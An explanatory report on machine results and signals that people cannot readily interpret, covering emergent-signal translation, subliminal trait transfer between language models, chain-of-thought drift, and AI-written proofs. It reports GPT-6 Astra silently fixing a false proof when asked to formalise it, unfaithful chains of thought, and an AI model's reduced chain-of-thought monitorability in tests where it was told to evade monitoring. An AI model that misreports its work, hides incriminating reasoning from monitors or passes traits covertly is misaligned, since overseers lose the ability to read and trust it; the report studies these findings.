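In a toy example invented for this report, a car is equally likely to be in any of four places. The network always sends a certain signal when the car is about to enter the junction, sends it half the time when the car is inside, and never sends it elsewhere. The table compares the belief this signal produces about the car's location with the beliefs produced by three human phrases.

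| Message | About to enter | Inside | Just left | Far away | Distance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's signal | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | – |
| "At the junction" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.08 |
| "About to enter" | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |
| "OK" | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.08 |

The best translation is "at the junction". A more conventional method would choose whatever people say most often in the situations where the network sends the signal. That could be "OK", which would give the listener no information.

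The translation that gives a listener the most accurate belief doesn't always lead to the best action. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, the speaker's language has a name for each of three shapes, while the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon is large, the other shape with many sides is small, and the only shape with few sides is large. If the translator translates "hexagon" as "many", the listener's belief is as accurate as her language allows, but she has to guess which lever to pull. Translating it as "few" leads her to pull the right lever but gives her a false belief about the shape.

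Andreas and colleagues choose "many" because they want people to understand the machine as well as cooperate with it. They also prove that if the distance, measured with natural logarithms, is at most D and rewards range from 0 to 1, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) of reward on average. For "at the junction", D is about 0.057, so the loss is at most 0.34. For the hexagon, D is about 0.69, which puts the limit above 1, the largest loss possible anyway.

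The method worked better for naming colours and describing birds than for driving. In the driving game, a simulated human listener had to decide which of two situations a message came from. It was right 57% of the time with translated network messages and 77% of the time with messages from people, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method can only choose among phrases that people have already used, and it needs a description of the situations that messages might be about. If that description covered only the mushrooms seen so far, the method would translate the mushroom robot's beep as "red", with a distance of zero. Adding brown mushrooms with marks would increase the distance, so people could at least see that "red" was not an exact translation.

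### Preferences hidden in numbers

Language models can also influence each other through text that looks meaningless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can acquire another's preferences from data that seem to have nothing to do with them, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed their design:

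1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves some animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts 100 times each.

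With Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. But without the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they consider it an artifact of the method.

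*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests how numbers can transmit a preference. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. This shift makes it favour the animal and slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift and, because it is the same network as the teacher, starts to favour the animal too. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared.

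A love of wolves might affect the numbers differently in another network, so the same numbers would not produce the same preference there. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. If so, subliminal learning nearly fits Bennett's claim that two parties need similar solutions, because a signal would work only if its receiver was built like its sender.

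However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect does not strictly require a shared starting point. They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared the students with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and how much those students typically gained over their own controls.

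| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lower shares are well above chance, but the effect is much weaker without shared starting weights. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a network's weights, so LoRA isn't necessary either.

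Part of the signal is simple enough for a person to detect. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A person could do the same count, but nothing in the result would suggest an elephant rather than a bear. They would have to test a suitable network to find out which animal it was.

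The models also pass on something less definite than a word. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher model that loves emerald can make a student model favour green more strongly than emerald. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that studies of preferences have used teachers that like the thing in question, so the studies can't show whether the student acquires the liking or only the concept.

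### Why chains of thought can drift from human language

A model can also produce signals for its own use. Many language models now write a chain of thought before they answer. People can usually read these chains of thought, but later training can change how the models write. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. This reward does not require the chain of thought to stay in normal English.

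They connect this to earlier research on invented codes, including a 2020 experiment in which the meanings of words shifted as language models played referential games. In their own tests, when the task was new to the models, they drifted further from human language under this kind of reinforcement learning than when they learned from written examples. Training runs that began with the same model and data drifted in different ways, so even a closely related model might be unable to read the resulting language.

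The cited examples of odd wording vary a good deal. One, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, reads "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. The wording is hard for outsiders, but programmers would recognise much of the jargon. A passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which the evaluation organisation METR uncovered, contains the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", which have no apparent connection to the surrounding text.

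Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the best score a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working, so this result does not mean that better reasoning must become less readable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the right one half the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.6, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 2.8, even if their working is no different from what people write.

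They reply that if a model wrote the same faulty working as people and still answered correctly, the working would no longer mean what it used to. That is reasonable, but a model could also improve by writing correct working in plain English, as the best human solvers do. There is some practical evidence, however, of a trade-off between readability and performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that its model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that training it to use one language made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance.

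### Whether unreadable reasoning helps

Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose as evidence that unreadable passages are useful to the model that writes them. Jose found that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, wrote passages that looked like nonsense, and that performance fell considerably without them. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* casts doubt on the figures for R1. It repeated the experiment, with the main change being that R1 ran on a different company's servers. R1 answers 100 difficult science questions three times each, and another model, GPT-4o, scores how illegible the reasoning is.

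The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. In the original data, 20% of responses scored 7 or more, but in the new data none scored above 5. R1 also gave fully correct answers slightly more often (40.5%, compared with 36.6%). Of the 60 most illegible responses in the original data, 42 led to wrong answers. The first company's copy of R1 was therefore probably faulty, and that fault, rather than a private language, may have caused much of the nonsense.

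Jose largely accepted this criticism but added that unreadable text could still help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help it more. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it compared two copies of R1 and did not test the effect of removing the unreadable passages. For R1, then, there is no good evidence that unreadable reasoning is better than readable reasoning, and whether it is better than none remains uncertain.

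Such scores also depend on what counts as legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies use an AI to judge legibility and others ask people. It adds that a chain of thought can make sense from one line to the next and still leave out steps that only a strong model could fill in. A person could then read every sentence and still not be able to follow the argument.

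Readable reasoning can also mislead, like the school method Claude described when asked how it had added two numbers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. Anyone who saw only one argument might have accepted it as the model's reason.

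### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

The most recent concern is how much a chain of thought reveals, rather than whether people can read it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra has lower "monitorability" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a passage from the accompanying model card in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the term refers to how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

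OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include such information, but found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also says that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. These results suggest that people could understand everything Astra writes and still miss some of its reasons, but not that Astra has developed a language of its own.

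A different design could reduce the role of words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped" transformers, which pass their activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before they write anything. The experts it cites feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra itself. To read that reasoning, people would have to translate lists of numbers, as Andreas and colleagues did for the two cars, but without a short list of situations that the numbers might describe.

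## Machine results that people could use before they could explain them

People can use a machine's result without following its reasoning if they can check the result itself. They have done so with an electronic circuit, a move in Go, designs for physics experiments and, in 2026, mathematical proofs. The checks differed a good deal in what they could confirm.

### A circuit with disconnected parts

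In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. He used a corner of the chip with 100 cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and the circuit had no clock, so many people thought the task was impossible.

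Thompson used a *genetic algorithm*, a procedure that imitates natural selection:

1. Create 50 random designs, each a string of 1,800 bits that determines what the cells do and how they connect.
2. Load each design onto the chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone, and score the design by how much its average output voltage differs between the tones.
3. Keep the best design. Fill the other 49 places with offspring of the current designs, with high scorers more likely to be parents and about three random changes in each string.
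4. Repeat from step 2.

Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took about two weeks. The best design in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the tone. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first set aside every cell with no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then searched for cells he could hold at a constant value without making the circuit worse. The circuit got worse when he held some of the set-aside cells constant, even though, according to the circuit diagram, they could not affect the output. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

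Engineers know about both effects, but they design digital chips so that they can ignore them. They treat each cell as a switch that is on or off, although it is a group of transistors whose voltage can vary continuously. The genetic algorithm rewarded any behaviour that separated the tones, including behaviour that a digital designer would try to prevent. In Bennett's terms, the solution can be described in the vocabulary of physics but not in that of the circuit diagram. The solution came from blind variation and selection, so a solution can be foreign to people even if nothing intelligent produced it.

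Later tests explained part of the circuit. When the input voltage goes high, most of the circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, which ordinary logic can explain. The circuit then appears inactive until the input drops. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Researchers looked for hidden activity that could have timed the input and found none. A computer simulation of the circuit didn't reproduce its behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

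The same design also worked less well on another chip of the same model, and warming or cooling the original chip shifted the frequencies it distinguished. Thompson's check had been reliable for one chip in one laboratory. Someone who understood the circuit might have predicted that it would depend on the individual chip and its temperature, but the test scores did not show this.

### A strange move and some strange detectors

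The best-known example from a game is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players normally avoided this because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. A network in AlphaGo that was trained on human games estimated the chance that a person would choose the move at about one in 10,000. The commentators were baffled, and one thought at first that it was a mistake.

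AlphaGo won the game, although a win is weak evidence that any particular move was good. Professionals later explained the move in familiar terms, as giving up territory at the side for influence over the centre. They worked this out from the board, not from the program's calculations, so their explanation is a reason to play the move but may or may not be AlphaGo's reason. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess, they already had the concepts they needed but had not expected them to apply in that position.

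Machine-designed experiments can be checked in a different way, by simulating them. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) used an algorithm to design detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint distortions of space produced by events such as collisions between black holes. These detectors split laser light into several beams and compare them. The algorithm tested arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other standard parts in a simulator and scored each one by its sensitivity. Some of the designs looked very odd to physicists but were more sensitive in the simulator than the best human designs. The team worked out the ideas behind some of them and published about 50 for others to study.

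Thompson's circuit could exploit any physical effect on the chip, including ones nobody had thought of. A simulated detector can use only the physics that people have written into the simulator, so an explanation is easier to find. But its score is only as reliable as the simulator, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the detector would work if someone built it.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

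With the programming language Lean, people can check a mathematical result almost perfectly and still understand very little of it. Someone writes out the proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to verify every step. This gives mathematicians what Juba and Sudan called sensing, a reliable way to tell success from failure, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that it can. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) says the breakdown involves a vortex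 that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the result because the Lean code compiled, meaning Lean had accepted every step, but that they had learned little from the accompanying 166-page paper. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper leaves out the rationale and doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

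On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, including claimed solutions to several famous problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People had to find any mistakes in the rest themselves. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others.

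Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three more claims, which followed on 26 October. The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about rotating a thin needle in as little space as possible. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can be. OpenAI published its model's work on both. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has kept this 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct. Until they or others can check it, people have neither a certificate nor an explanation.

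### When the readable proof is a different proof

A Lean proof is hard to read, so mathematicians hope to learn the ideas from the accompanying paper. This works only if the paper and the code contain the same argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two can differ.

One of their examples is the claim that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

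is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative for such *x*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead. (At *x* = 0 this gives −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1.) When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it silently corrected the factors and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean code as a certificate for the original argument would have accepted a false proof.

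They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, the paper limits how sharply one function can vary by using limits on another function and its derivatives. It needs to control four more derivatives of the second function than of the first, while the closest Lean version needs five more, which makes the Lean result weaker. The two versions also sum different infinite series to get their estimates. Elsewhere, a bound on the effects of pressure differs in both its statement and its proof.

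Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the computer checked a different proof from the one people are trying to learn from. Similarly, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 did not match how it actually added them.

Their paper also argues that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This limit concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare one paper with its Lean version, as the three mathematicians did. But it means they can't assume the translation is right just because the code compiles.

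### A proof that nobody can survey

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every number the function turns into zero has a real part of exactly one half. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given value differs as little as possible from the formula that estimates it.

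Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The statement is the real Riemann Hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it.
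- The code proves that statement and not some other one, as two independent comparison tools confirmed.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages.

The fourth ground needs several checkers because any one could be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

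Only the first ground requires people to understand the mathematics, and even there they need to understand only the statement at the top. They don't have to share any meaning with Claude about the 17 million lines below it. This makes the check very powerful, but it is also why people learn so little from a successful check.

Alpöge does not fully understand the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach but Claude supplied key steps, and he warned in a footnote that his summary of these steps "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in this state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that having a proof is now clearly different from understanding it. Few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, and Maynard said they had really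 wanted to know why it was true.

Philosophers have discussed this situation since the first famous computer proof, in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. The proof relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this counts as a proof. He thought that a proof had always been something a mathematician could *survey*, meaning read through and verify as a whole. Anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem relies partly on a machine having run correctly, which is more like trusting an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that if mathematicians call it a theorem, they have changed what they mean by "proof".

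One reply is that surveying is only a way to check a proof, so a better way of checking can replace it. On this view, mathematicians know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and know it more securely than many results that only a few referees have read. This seems right about truth, but Tymoczko's point still holds for the source of that confidence, which is evidence about how some programs behave. Formal verification of the four-colour theorem in 2005 (the date given in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*) made the result more certain without making the long list of cases any easier to survey.

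The Riemann proof is also harder to grasp than Appel and Haken's. Appel and Haken devised the plan of their proof and wrote the programs that carried it out, so the individual cases were the only part they could not grasp. Alpöge is unsure about parts of the Riemann proof's plan. Reading his code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and he has written that much of it is "garbage" he should have removed.

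The content is still not alien in Cappelen and Dever's sense. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, so it must define every new term, step by step, using terms that mathematicians already have. In principle, a person could translate every line into ordinary mathematical language, but there would still be no shared rationale.

Campante asks in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* what use knowledge is if humans can't understand it. A correct proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be useful even if no one understood it, because many published theorems assume that the hypothesis is true, and the proof would remove that assumption from all of them. But mathematicians also hope for ideas that they can apply to other problems, and a proof they can't understand wouldn't provide those.

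On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with no outside force on the fluid. Its proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked it.

### How often an explanation follows

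Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often people fail to explain a machine's result. Failures seldom get a paper of their own, though Thompson mentions some earlier runs that failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold. Results that people understand immediately don't seem mysterious, so they never become famous examples.

OpenAI's October release is unusual because the company said how many problems it had tried. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, out of roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one group for every 11 problems, but it isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds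 of Breakthroughs*). The figures also don't show how many of the proofs mathematicians can follow.

Failed attempts could also help people understand the successful ones. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches their models tried and abandoned, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports. Someone who knows why the obvious methods fail can often see what a less obvious step is for. A finished proof doesn't explain why those methods fail, even if a computer has checked it line by line.

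How long people have had to study a result also matters. Players have studied move 37 for ten years, and a determined attempt to explain the circuit left some of it unexplained. The Riemann proof was only four days old when Alpöge apologised for the state of its code. He expects that most of the argument will prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route, and he has promised to write the proof out properly.
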